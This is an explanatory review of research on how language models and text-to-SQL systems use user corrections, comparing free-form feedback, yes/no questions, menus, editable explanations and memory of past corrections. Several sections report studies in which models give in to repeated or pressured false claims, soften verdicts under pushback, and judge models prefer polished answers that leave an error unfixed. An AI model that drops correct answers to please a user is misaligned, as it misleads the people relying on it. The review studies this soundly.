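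People might do better or worse than that. The team judged the sentence "You should not use greater than" complete. The question asked for types of school that have two schools, and the query had looked for two or more. A reader still has to infer that the number should be exactly two. The team judged "You should use races table" only partial. The question asked for the names of races held between 2009 and 2011, and the query had searched for racing circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011. Someone who knows SQL could probably write the right query from the question alone.

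The 81.5% is more useful as an estimate of how often people wrote a usable correction, *u* in the introduction's formula. If EditSQL succeeded only with complete feedback, it applied about 31% of usable corrections (25.16 divided by 81.5). People gave incomplete feedback mostly when the query was far from right.

The team also estimated how much corrections would raise the accuracy of the whole system. Seq2Struct already had 427 of the 1,034 questions right, so if the model repairs a share *X* of the 511 wrong queries with explanations, then:

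**accuracy = (427 + 511·*X*) / 1,034**

Accuracy rises from 41.3% to 53.7% when the model repairs 25.16% of the wrong queries that have an explanation (*X* = 0.2516). It would reach 81.6% if *X* were 0.815. Repairing all of them would raise accuracy only to 90.7%, because the other 96 wrong queries had no explanation for a user to comment on.

The formula assumes that users object to all 511 wrong queries and none of the 427 right ones. If they also rejected about 15 right queries, as SPLASH's annotators did, and the model then made them all wrong, the 53.7% would fall to about 52%.

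### Writing the changes instead of the query

NL-EDIT (Elgohary et al., 2021) works in three steps and has the model write a list of changes to the query instead of a whole new one.

1. **Read the feedback in context.** The model receives the feedback along with the question, the schema and the English explanation of the wrong query. It gets the explanation instead of the SQL because that is what the user saw and tends to echo. The program also marks connections between these texts, for example between the words "step 2" in the feedback and the contents of that step. Context helps with ambiguous requests. "Find last name" could mean that the last name should replace the first name or go next to it, but if the question asks for full names, the user must want both.
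2. **Generate the edits.** Each edit adds one item to a clause of the query or removes one from it.
3. **Apply them.** An ordinary program carries out the edits on the wrong query. Anything the edits don't mention stays as it was.

The paper illustrates this with a query about students' grades. For each student id, the wrong query returns the highest grade, counting only grades above 20 and leaving out anyone on the list of graduates. Suppose the user wants the average grade instead of the highest, wants graduates included, and wants the list in order of id. That takes four edits:

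| Clause | Remove | Add |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT` | maximum grade | average grade |
| `WHERE` | id not in the list of graduates | – |
| `ORDER BY` | – | id |

The program then produces the corrected query:

```
SELECT id, AVG(grade) FROM assignments
WHERE grade > 20
GROUP BY id ORDER BY id
```

NL-EDIT fully repaired 41.17% of SPLASH's test queries, 16 percentage points more than EditSQL. It reduced the number of errors in 72.4% of the queries but added errors to 16.9%, even though the users had been right to object. EditSQL added errors to 23.5%.

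NL-EDIT repaired 41.17% of the queries with the users' feedback, roughly double the 19.8% repaired by a version that never saw any feedback. That version could still repair some queries because it had learned which mistakes parsers tend to make.

In some failures, NL-EDIT made the requested edit but also made others that it shouldn't have. Someone asked which city and country Alton airport is in, and the query included an unwanted condition that the country be the USA. When the user asked to remove that condition, NL-EDIT also removed the condition on the airport's name, so the query would have listed every airport. Among queries with a single error that NL-EDIT failed to repair, 29% had the right edit plus irrelevant ones. In other failures, NL-EDIT picked the wrong column. When a user wrote that the players should be left-handed, it added a condition on their date of birth.

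The team then tried NL-EDIT on errors from three better parsers, without any further training:

| Parser | Accuracy alone | Wrong queries repaired | Accuracy with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Struct | 41.3% | 41.1% | 61.6% |
| EditSQL | 57.6% | 28.0% | 66.6% |
| TaBERT | 65.2% | 22.7% | 71.1% |
| RAT-SQL | 69.7% | 21.3% | 74.0% |

NL-EDIT's gain shrinks from 20.3 points to 4.3 with RAT-SQL, partly because a better parser leaves fewer errors to repair. NL-EDIT also repaired a smaller share of RAT-SQL's errors. If it had repaired 41.1% of them, as it did with the weaker parser, the gain would have been about 8.3 points.

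Human corrections are slow to collect, so researchers also trained these models on simulated ones. NL-EDIT used a program to introduce errors into correct queries and templates to describe the repairs. For example, if the program deleted a limit on the number of rows, the feedback would be that only the top few rows are needed. Without these 50,000 examples, NL-EDIT's accuracy was 35.0%.

Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, trained a language model to reword such templates as people would. They added about 2,400 of its sentences, written about EditSQL's mistakes, to the training data for a correction model. The share of EditSQL's errors that the model repaired rose from 25.7% to 29.2%. Adding the templates without rewording them produced no gain, which suggests that a correction model needs practice with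 the way people actually write. (Yan and colleagues scored repairs more strictly and left out some examples, so these figures aren't comparable with NL-EDIT's.)

### Good feedback that the model fails to use

Current language models need no special training to receive a correction, because the user can type it as the next message. They often fix the problem once they are corrected. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 89% of the problems in naturalistic examples when given the feedback, and a small one resolved 53%.

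On harder problems, models can fail even after many rounds of accurate feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini used the right answer to explain the mistake without revealing that answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

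Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would reach if it used all the feedback properly. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short of that level. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the shortfall was 3 to 8 points.

Models also repeated their errors. Some of the tests were multiple choice, so with four options, a model that ruled out each wrong answer would reach the right one by the fourth attempt. Instead, the models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

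To check whether the feedback was at fault, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the test and whether Claude used extended thinking. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Some of the percentages are based on very few problems, though. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and the GPQA split for Claude with extended thinking, 85.7% to 14.3%, would result from just seven problems divided six to one.

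"Failure to use feedback" may also include problems that were too hard for the model. A model can understand that its derivative is wrong and still be unable to work out the right one. Because the feedback never contained the final answer, these results apply best to users who can point out a mistake but can't correct it themselves. Someone who writes "I want the name of the locations" gives the model a much easier task.

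The team tested several explanations for the failures and ruled out most of them. Models were no more likely to resist correction when they had answered confidently, when the subject was familiar, or when the problem had many steps. Different models also failed on different questions. With extended thinking, Claude started with higher scores on several tests but still levelled off below the target.

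Since each problem had one final answer, the experiment can't show whether a model damaged something else while making a correction, as NL-EDIT did with the Alton airport query. That risk is greater for long documents and programs, where most of the work may have been right. A model may also have to revise its work several times as the user's wishes become clearer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this and found that models lost track when a simulated user revealed the parts of a request over several turns and the models could answer before they had them all.

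### When the user is wrong

A model that always obeyed users would avoid much of this friction, but it would also accept their mistakes. An early test of this, *The Earth is Flat because* by Xu, Lin and colleagues, paired factual questions that models could answer correctly with persuasive misinformation. Over several turns of conversation, models came to assert false claims that they had been able to reject at first.

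A model may accept a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false, or because it gives in when challenged. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an experiment that helps to distinguish the two. As one of them explains in Stuff (2026), each model first wrote true and false statements about a film or novel, then judged in a separate conversation which were true. The researchers then challenged it with the false statements it had written. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the errors. The experiment covered 1,000 films and 1,000 novels, with more than 40,000 questions. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, none of the models was fully consistent, and Claude resisted the challenges best.

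Repetition alone can also lead a model to accept a false statement. In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez, Zachary Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models, up to 50 times in one conversation. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini).

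Financial Express reports that GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of the 100 statements, but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it went back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same claim. A user who stopped just after it accepted the claim would have come away with the false version.

*AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that seven models affirmed the false claims in between 0.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 12.3% (GPT-3.5) of their responses. If the researchers repeated every statement 50 times, 0.08% would be four responses out of 5,000. All seven models were more likely to affirm false claims about obscure subjects, where users are least likely to notice the error.

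The models ranked differently when the prompts became more argumentative. *Study*, Kelley's university news article about the research, reports that DeepSeek-R1 was then the most easily persuaded, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm. Its result may therefore reflect a scoring problem more than a tendency to give in.

In two other studies from late 2026, the user disagrees with something the model has said, which is closer to correcting an answer than repeating a false statement is. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University presented one of them at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. According to TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), models at first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as the Earth being flat, but could end up repeating it after a few turns of pushback.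 In the other, a related preprint, another model played a mistaken user who persisted for up to 25 turns, and more conversations had gone wrong by the later checkpoints.

The other study is a report from UNESCO and University College London, *Can we trust AI on climate information?* (November 2026). The researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions, using plain disagreement, false claims of expertise and invented evidence. According to *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026), all 15 models gave up a significant share of their right answers, most of them at the first objection. The report names only two of the models and gives no results by model, so readers can't tell whether the models they use were among the worst.

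These studies differ on how much pressure it takes to change a model's answer. In the Cincinnati and Texas A&M study, a first objection usually failed, whereas in the UNESCO study it was often enough. The subject may explain some of the difference. A model's training data contains many statements that the Earth is round, but probably far fewer about a particular detail of climate science. That would fit the Arizona result on obscure subjects.

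The newest chatbots have done better in informal tests. For TWiT, the presenter Mikah Sargent told GPT-6 that Sydney was the capital of Australia and that 51 was a prime number. He pushed three times on each claim, ending by saying he was getting frustrated, and GPT-6 kept to the right answer every time. Illingworth had 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about false claims on climate change. Only ChatGPT yielded, after he claimed to be a scientist. Six pushes on two well-known facts and 27 conversations are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that results from GPT-3.5 shouldn't be applied to the chatbots of late 2026.

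Progress hasn't been uniform, however. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) tested models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections. Under sustained misleading arguments, GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice test was only 27.3%. They also found that newer open models tended to be more sycophantic.

Models can also give in without reversing their answer. Sargent described a quarrel in which one friend, Alex, had cancelled on another at short notice, and GPT-6 judged Alex to be more in the wrong. When Sargent, writing as Alex, objected twice without adding any facts about the evening, GPT-6 softened its verdict to "only slightly" more in the wrong. A study that counts only reversed answers would record this as resistance.

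### Why it is hard to fix both problems

What the user supplies probably helps explain why models resist accurate feedback but accept false claims. Jiang and colleagues' feedback pointed out an error and left the model to find the right answer. Sargent supplied "Sydney", so the model only had to agree. If a user names a specific answer, the model can easily adopt it, whether it is right or wrong.

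Training a model to give in more readily would help users who are right and harm those who are wrong. The introduction's formula shows how much depends on telling them apart. Suppose a model can't distinguish good corrections from bad ones, so it applies both at the same rate. Then *a* and *c* are equal, and the formula becomes:

**net gain = *a*·[*e·d·u* − (1 − *e*)·*f*]**

The model should accept every correction if the part in brackets is positive and none if it is negative. With the introduction's invented numbers, the bracket is 0.040 − 0.045, which is slightly negative, so this model should ignore its users' corrections. With the same users, a model that applied 90% of good corrections and 30% of bad ones gained 2.25 answers per hundred.

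A model could start from how often objections are right, which depends on who is objecting. If one answer in ten is wrong, about 75% of objections from people like SPLASH's annotators would be right, but only about 24% of those from people like the participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The model should treat an objection from the first group as probably right and one from the second as probably wrong, but check its answer in either case. The comparison is rough, since Shaw and Nave measured whether people followed the chatbot's advice, and some who rejected it might never have said so. It also ignores what the user wrote, and an objection that identifies a specific mistake is better evidence of an error than "That's not right."

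The subject of the correction also matters. The annotators compared a query with a request, while Shaw and Nave's participants solved reasoning problems. A user who says "I want names, not addresses" is describing their own wishes, so the model has little reason to dispute this. But a user's wishes are irrelevant to whether 51 is prime. A model could therefore accept corrections about what users want and still resist corrections about facts. This is harder when a message mixes the two. A user who writes "Use the right population figure, 12 million" certainly wants the correct figure but may be wrong about what it is.

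### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Several remedies for stubbornness assume that the user is right. Jiang and colleagues first made the models' answers more varied from one round to the next, which barely helped. They then generated 25 answers at a time and threw out any that the model had already given. This worked better, though accuracy still fell short of the target. Throwing out earlier answers was safe in their experiment because all of those answers were wrong. If a user objected to a correct answer, the same method would throw it out and make the model choose among wrong ones.

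Starting a new conversation is safer than continuing a long one. In the Arizona study, the researchers took responses in which a model had affirmed a false statement and showed them to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed, and the long conversation had kept them from using it. A model that rarely affirmed false statements would have had few responses to correct, so the 100% rate may mean less for some of the four than for others. A chatbot could similarly review a disputed answer without seeing how often or how angrily the user had objected, though it would still need any new facts the user had supplied.

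Checking works best when the facts can settle the matter without anyone having to trust the user or the model. GPT-6 could reject the claim about 51 by showing that 3 times 17 is 51, which the user could confirm in seconds. For a disputed date or a drug dose, the model would have to consult a source. None of these results compares a model that can look things up with one that can't, so they don't measure how much a source would help.

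A model could also ask users for their evidence. A question such as "Where did you see that figure?" takes little effort and might expose a guess. But a mistaken or dishonest user could reply with invented evidence like the UNESCO researchers', so the model would have to check the evidence too. TWiT recommends a similar check for users, who can ask a chatbot why it changed its answer and verify the facts it gives. That is good advice for someone who was only testing the chatbot, but it is harder to follow for someone who asked because they didn't know the answer.

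## Plain-language correction compared with yes/no answers, choices and direct editing

Instead of writing a correction that the model might misread, users can answer specific questions, choose from a menu, or edit the system's work. Researchers have built systems of each kind for database queries. The "film" query from the introduction, which returned addresses when the user wanted location names, is a simple case for comparing them.

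### Questions that the system asks

In *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2019) tried to spare users the work of finding the error. Their system, MISP, works with a parser that builds a query piece by piece and gives each piece a probability. If the probability falls below a set threshold, MISP asks the user about that piece. For the "film" query, it might ask, "Does the system need to return information about 'Address'?" If the user says yes, the parser continues. If the user says no, MISP rules out that column and the parser proposes its next best guess. After the user has rejected the original piece and three alternatives, MISP goes back to the original.

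Users of MISP don't have to know SQL or spot the mistake unaided. But MISP asks only about parts of the query where the parser's confidence is low, so it doesn't ask about errors made with high confidence. Yao and colleagues tested it with a simulated user, a program that answered each question from the correct query. On WikiSQL, a set of questions that each concern a single table, a parser called SQLova returned the right result 85.3% of the time. MISP raised this to 93.9% with fewer than one question per query on average. Asking about every part of the query raised it to 97.4%, but took about 6.5 questions per query.

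On the harder Spider questions, the parser alone got 19.0% of the queries right. Even when MISP asked the simulated user about every piece of a query and offered up to ten alternatives for each, accuracy rose to only 52.2%, with nearly 15 questions per query. Some errors remained because the right piece was too far down the parser's list, and others because an earlier mistake made the question pointless. For example, if the parser had already chosen the wrong column, no condition on that column could be right.

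Real people gained much less than the simulated user. For each parser, three graduate students who knew only basic SQL worked through the same 100 test questions. The table shows the share of queries that matched the gold query.

| Parser | No questions | Simulated user | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxSQLNet (Spider) | 18.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% |
| SQLNet (WikiSQL) | 58.0% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
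| SQLova (WikiSQL) | 83.0% | 92.0% | 83.7% |

The students hardly helped the best parser by one measure and made it slightly worse by another. With their help, 88.0% of its queries returned the right result, instead of 89.0%. A one-point difference on 100 questions could be chance, but the introduction's formula predicts this pattern when an accurate system uses feedback from people who are sometimes mistaken.

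Many of the mistakes came from the set-up. The students had not written the questions, such as "name the city for kanjiža", and few people would know that the table being queried lists Kanjiža as an urban settlement. When the students could see that table's contents and the gold query beforehand, SQLova's score rose to 90.7%, but this test was too generous because they had seen the answer. People asking about their own data would probably score between that and the 83.7% in the results table.

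*DialSQL* (Gur, Yavuz and colleagues, 2018) uses multiple-choice questions to correct queries. In its example, a user asks which countries joined NATO before 2004, but the query counts the countries that joined in 2004. DialSQL asks whether the user wants the total number of results. When the user says no, it offers the average number or all the results. It then asks whether the joining date is 2004 and, after another no, offers "date of join is before 2004" and "date of invitation is before 2004". The user repairs both errors by choosing from these options, without writing anything. *What Do You Mean by That?* (2020) describes a similar multiple-choice method that works with any parser.

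With a simulated user choosing from five options per question, DialSQL raised SQLNet's accuracy on WikiSQL from 61.3% to 69.0%. Offering ten options made no notable difference. When the simulated user could supply the right replacement directly, accuracy reached 83.7%. Choosing from a list therefore gave only about a third of the gain that free answers to the same kind of question could have given. However, the simulated user always knew the right replacement, and DialSQL never had to interpret it.

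With real people, DialSQL raised accuracy from 58% to 65% on 100 questions, compared with 75% with the simulated user. People chose "None of the above" 15% of the time, often because DialSQL proposed replacing a condition that was already right. Without that option, they would have had to introduce an error into the query.

### Menus and editable explanations

*DIY* ("Debug-It-Yourself"), a 2021 paper, presents a technique that lets users choose which part of a query to correct, so someone who has noticed an error doesn't have to wait for the system to ask about it. The system links words in the question to parts of the query and gives each link a drop-down menu of alternatives. In the "film" case, a user could open the menu for "locations" and swap `Address` for `Location_Name`. DIY also breaks the query into steps, with an explanation and intermediate results for each. However, the menus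 can only replace parts already in the query, so users can't use them to add a missing filter or table.

A text box has no such limit, but *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that with free text the system has to infer both which part of the query to change and what change the user wants, and that this can be as hard as interpreting the original question.

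Their system, STEPS, asks users to make the correction inside the explanation. It splits the query into clauses and describes each one in English, in the order the database carries them out. For the "film" query, the last step would be to return the address, and the user would type "location name" over "address". STEPS compares the old sentence with the new one to find where the change belongs. If the user has only replaced a name or value, or added or removed a column to return, an ordinary program edits the SQL. For anything more complicated, a model rewrites that clause and changes the others only if they need adjusting to fit the new one.

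Users of STEPS still write in plain language, but they have to write what the step should do. "Address is wrong" would be a useful start to a free-form correction, but it would not work as a step. STEPS also has to interpret the edited step, and it can misinterpret it. When one step asked for all categories "where the total cost of therapy exceeds 1000", STEPS filtered individual rows instead of the totals. Other mistakes occurred when two tables had a column with the same name and the user did not say which one they meant.

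In simulation, STEPS raised a parser's accuracy on the Spider questions from 57.6% to 97.9%, compared with 64.4% for MISP, 64.7% for DIY and 66.6% for NL-EDIT (the free-form system in the previous section). The comparison is unfair to NL-EDIT because its figure comes from sentences that people wrote. The simulated user of STEPS found every wrong or missing step by checking the gold query, then filled in a reworded description of the right one. This gave STEPS the answer in the same style of sentence that its model was trained on.

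Tian and colleagues' study with 24 real users is more informative. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. For each tool, participants had ten minutes to complete up to eight tasks by typing a question, checking the resulting query and repairing it if necessary. They could see the SQL but not edit it.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
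| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

People who had never used SQL did about as well as those who knew it, which suggests that non-experts can correct queries that are explained to them in English. The 86% includes some queries that would have been right at the first attempt, so it doesn't measure how often people fixed errors.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from editing the explanation rather than reading it. Of the 24 participants, 22 said they highly appreciated the explanations, while 14 found it hard to understand and check queries with MISP or DIY. STEPS may have done better largely because it helped people find the errors. Comparing it with a tool that had the same explanations and a text box for corrections would have separated the two effects. NL-EDIT works much like that, and Tian and colleagues wanted to include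 it but could not get it to run.

### Repairing queries that are known to be wrong

In an earlier study by several of the same researchers, participants could also edit the SQL by hand, and the differences between tools almost disappeared. Ning and colleagues recruited 26 people aged 20 to 30 at a university in the American Midwest. Nine were SQL novices, ten were intermediate users and seven were experienced. They had 45 minutes to repair as many queries as they could and completed 22 on average. Every query was wrong, so the study didn't measure whether participants could detect errors.

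Ning and colleagues compared direct editing with three kinds of help: DIY's step-by-step explanation and menus, a query diagram from a tool called SQLVis, and a dialogue built on MISP.

| Help | Repairs that were correct | Average time for a correct repair | Participants who ranked it least useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct editing) | 55% | 109.7 seconds | 6 |
| Stepwise explanation and menus | 56% | 110.9 seconds | 0 |
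| Diagram | 60% | 115.9 seconds | 4 |
| Dialogue | 53% | 128.5 seconds | 16 |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and time (p = 0.52) could easily be due to chance. Direct editing was fastest on easy queries, at 32 seconds compared with 96 for the dialogue (p = 0.04). But this was the only result below the usual threshold of 0.05 in about 30 such tests, and chance alone would produce one or two.

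These results don't show that the four methods work equally well. When participants ignored the help and edited the SQL by hand, Ning and colleagues counted the attempt as direct editing. Participants used the dialogue in only 41% of the attempts where they had it, compared with 74% each for the explanation and the diagram. Most of the dialogue attempts therefore moved into the direct-editing group, probably leaving about 60 in the dialogue group. With so few attempts, the dialogue's 53% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

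Participants could also combine the help with direct editing, which would hide some of the differences that Tian and colleagues found. Most said that DIY helped them find the error, but half said it was not useful for repairing it, largely because its menus could only replace things. So one participant might find the error with DIY and type the repair, while another did both by hand.

The dialogue's poor results are weak evidence against free-form correction. Users mainly chose from a list of places where the error might be, even though Ning and colleagues describe the dialogue as a conversation in natural language. One participant complained that "none of the recommended options made sense". Another had a query with several errors, which a single choice could not fix.

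Users could also type where the error was and what should replace it, but MISP was a poor system for testing this because Yao and colleagues had designed it to rule out pieces that the user rejected. They mentioned free-form feedback only as future work. In Ning and colleagues' version, typed corrections often introduced new errors. When one participant asked for a different column in the list of results, the system also changed a column that linked two tables. A model trained on written corrections might have done better, although NL-EDIT sometimes made unwanted changes too.

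### What a correction adds to "that's wrong"

None of these database studies tested a current language model, which can interpret an ordinary sentence much better than MISP could. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) gives a better idea of what free-form correction can do now. It compares different amounts of feedback on the same kinds of error.

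They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and with answers from OpenAI's model o3. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then planted one error in each answer. It did this in four ways, which made 2,000 wrong answers:

- It reversed cause and effect, so that raising interest rates caused inflation instead of responding to it.
- It left out something crucial, such as the condition that limits a delete command to inactive accounts.
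- It swapped one name or number for another, such as one software library for a similar one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that a program went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

The model also wrote three short replies to each error, in the style of a hurried user. For the delete command, they might be "Wrong," "You're missing a condition," and "Add a condition so it only deletes inactive accounts." The first gives the same information as a "no" in binary feedback. The second identifies the problem, and the third also gives the fix.

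Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without a reply. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
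| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(For the smaller model, the paper's text gives a rise from 42.7% without feedback to 77.9% with a full correction, which conflicts with its tables.)

For both models, a full correction removed roughly two-thirds of the failures that remained without feedback. The larger model gained fewer points because it could find most of the errors itself. Telling the smaller model only that its answer was wrong produced about a third of the full gain, and telling it what was wrong produced about half. So a user who can identify the problem but doesn't know how to fix it can still help a good deal.

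The order of the three grades is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. The researchers tested the two weaker grades on only about 400 examples each. An appendix gives different figures for the larger model, which fixed 81.7% of errors without feedback, 84.9% when told only "wrong" and 90.9% when told what was wrong. On reversed causes, "wrong" alone lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. A fall that size could be chance in a sample of about 100, but a model told only that something is wrong may well change the wrong thing.

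Every answer in the experiment contained an error and every reply was accurate, so the results do not cover mistaken objections. The request to revise was also a hint that the answer was wrong, since people ordinarily ask a chatbot to revise an answer only when they have a reason to.

### Feedback from real conversations

The team repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases of feedback from real conversations. The larger model resolved 89% of problems with the user's remark and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. The previous section cited the 89% and 53% figures.

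These figures are much less reliable than those for planted errors. A person and the checking model agreed closely on whether revisions had fixed the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but only weakly on the real feedback (kappa 0.24). One reason may be that nobody knew the right answer. The checking model had to judge whether the revision did what the user had asked for, which is hard to tell from a remark such as "that's not right". It could also have counted a problem as resolved when the user was mistaken and the model gave in.

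The comparison without feedback is uneven for the same reason. A revision that improved an answer could still count as a failure if it did not address a remark the model was never given.

The sample also leaves out many of the corrections that users are best placed to make. The researchers kept only the 47.9% of remarks that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the researchers would have excluded that remark. A model cannot discover such a preference by rereading its answer, so feedback would probably help more in the excluded cases.

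### Why judge models preferred unrepaired answers

Earlier research had suggested that users' feedback did little to improve answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a model write new answers with and without the feedback, and an automatic scorer gave higher scores to those written without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a similar result when they used Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge model to choose the better of two revisions. For the larger model's revisions of planted errors, Gemini chose the version written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version written with it 27.2% of the time, and the rest were ties.

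That could have been reasonable if both versions had fixed the error. So the team looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed it and the other had not:

| Revisions compared | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, planted errors | 574 | 80.9% |
| Larger model, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Smaller model, real feedback | 274 | 54.0% |
| Larger model, real feedback | 215 | 34.0% |

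The checking model received the instructions for fixing each planted error, but the judge saw only the conversation and the two revisions, so it had to notice the error itself.

Judges tended to miss errors that they could not have fixed unaided. The team had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of the smaller model's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. This also explains why the judge did worse on the larger model's revisions, since the errors that model could not fix alone were harder for any judge to spot.

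Judges also seem to reward polish. A model told what is wrong mostly changes the content, whereas a model without feedback makes more changes to tone, layout and length. Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually detect a planted error when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time.

In another test, the team took revisions that had not fixed the error and had the larger model revise them again, both with and without feedback. The judge preferred the version without feedback 57.3% of the time and the version with feedback 28.9% of the time. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

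The results on planted errors are the best evidence of this bias. The results on real feedback relied on a checking model to determine which version had solved the problem, and people often disagreed with it. Some of the judge's choices that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been reasonable. But even with the 54.6% on planted errors, developers who use judge models to test a correction feature could conclude that the feature makes answers worse when it is fixing them.

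### Matching the channel to what the user knows

None of these studies tested all the channels on the same errors, and their measures differ, so the results in the table below can't be used to rank the channels. The results do show that yes/no questions and choices take little effort but work only if the system finds the error or includes the right option, while direct editing depends on the user's skill. Free-form correction is the most adaptable because users can point out a problem without knowing how to fix it, or include the fix if they know it.

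A system could also combine correction methods, for instance by offering a step-by-step explanation with menus for simple replacements and a text box for everything else. That would keep the explanation that people found useful in DIY and STEPS and remove the main weakness of menus.

| Channel | What the user must know | Effort | Information conveyed | Typical failure | Best measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
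| Saying "wrong" | That there is an error | A click or a word | At most one bit | The model changes the wrong thing | Smaller model fixed 59.5% of planted errors, up from 49.2% (simulated feedback) |
| Yes/no questions (MISP) | What they meant by their request | 0.5 to 2.6 questions per query | At most one bit per question, about a named part | The system never asks about a confident error | Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 63.3% |
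| Multiple choice (DialSQL) | Which option fits | About 5.6 turns per query | Up to 2.6 bits per choice, with five options and "none of the above" | The right option is missing | Accuracy rose from 58% to 65% |
| Drop-down menus (DIY) | Where the error is and what should replace it | A few clicks | The exact place and replacement | The repair needs an addition or a deletion | 68% of completed tasks correct |
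| Edited explanation (STEPS) | What the faulty step should do | Rewriting a phrase or sentence | The exact place, and the change in words | The new step is ambiguous | 86% of completed tasks correct |
| Free-form correction | What is wrong and, ideally, how to fix it | Writing a sentence | As much as the user writes | The model misreads it or changes too much | 41% of wrong queries repaired (NL-EDIT); 95.6% of planted errors fixed (simulated feedback) |
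| Direct edit of the SQL | SQL | About 110 seconds per correct repair | The exact change | The user cannot write the repair | 55% of repairs correct |

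## Using corrections to improve the model after the conversation

A correction that repairs one answer usually has no effect once the conversation ends. Someone who asks the theme-park database for names instead of addresses may get addresses again next week. Developers can prevent this by storing the correction and showing it to the model when a similar request arrives. They can also ask people to describe recurring faults, or train the model on users' reactions in many past conversations.

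Each of these methods lets a correction affect answers its writer never saw, so a correction that is right only for one person's request can make other answers worse.

### Storing a correction for later

Two systems from 2022 stored users' corrections without retraining the model. MemPrompt recorded requests that GPT-3 had misunderstood, along with the users' clarifications. For example, if a user asked for a word "similar to" another and GPT-3 gave one that sounded alike, the user could explain that they wanted a similar meaning. MemPrompt added that explanation to the prompt when a later request resembled the stored one. TeachMe did much the same for mistaken facts, storing users' corrections for use on later questions.

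A system that stores corrections also needs a way to determine when each one applies. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022), developers wrote corrections as rules that included the condition, such as "if a review gives 2 stars, the sentiment is negative". The system judged separately whether a rule applied and how to use it. With one to seven of these rules, accuracy rose by about 1 to 4 percentage points on parts of a review dataset.

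More recent results are less encouraging. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods on MemoryBench, where a simulated user comments on a model's answers and the model later receives new requests of similar kinds. Two of the methods retrieve past conversations, and the other four organise them into a memory first. The table shows average scores on the new requests.

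| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No stored feedback | 49.17 | 49.81 |
| Retrieval by shared words | 48.95 | 49.56 |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 48.83 | 49.42 |
| Best memory system (A-Mem) | 47.46 | 48.10 |
| Worst memory system (MemoryOS) | 43.01 | 43.44 |

All six methods scored lower than the same model did without stored feedback. The losses from simple retrieval were small enough to be due to chance, but the memory systems lost between 1.7 and 6.4 points. With both models, simple retrieval helped slightly on tasks with short answers and hurt on tasks with long ones.

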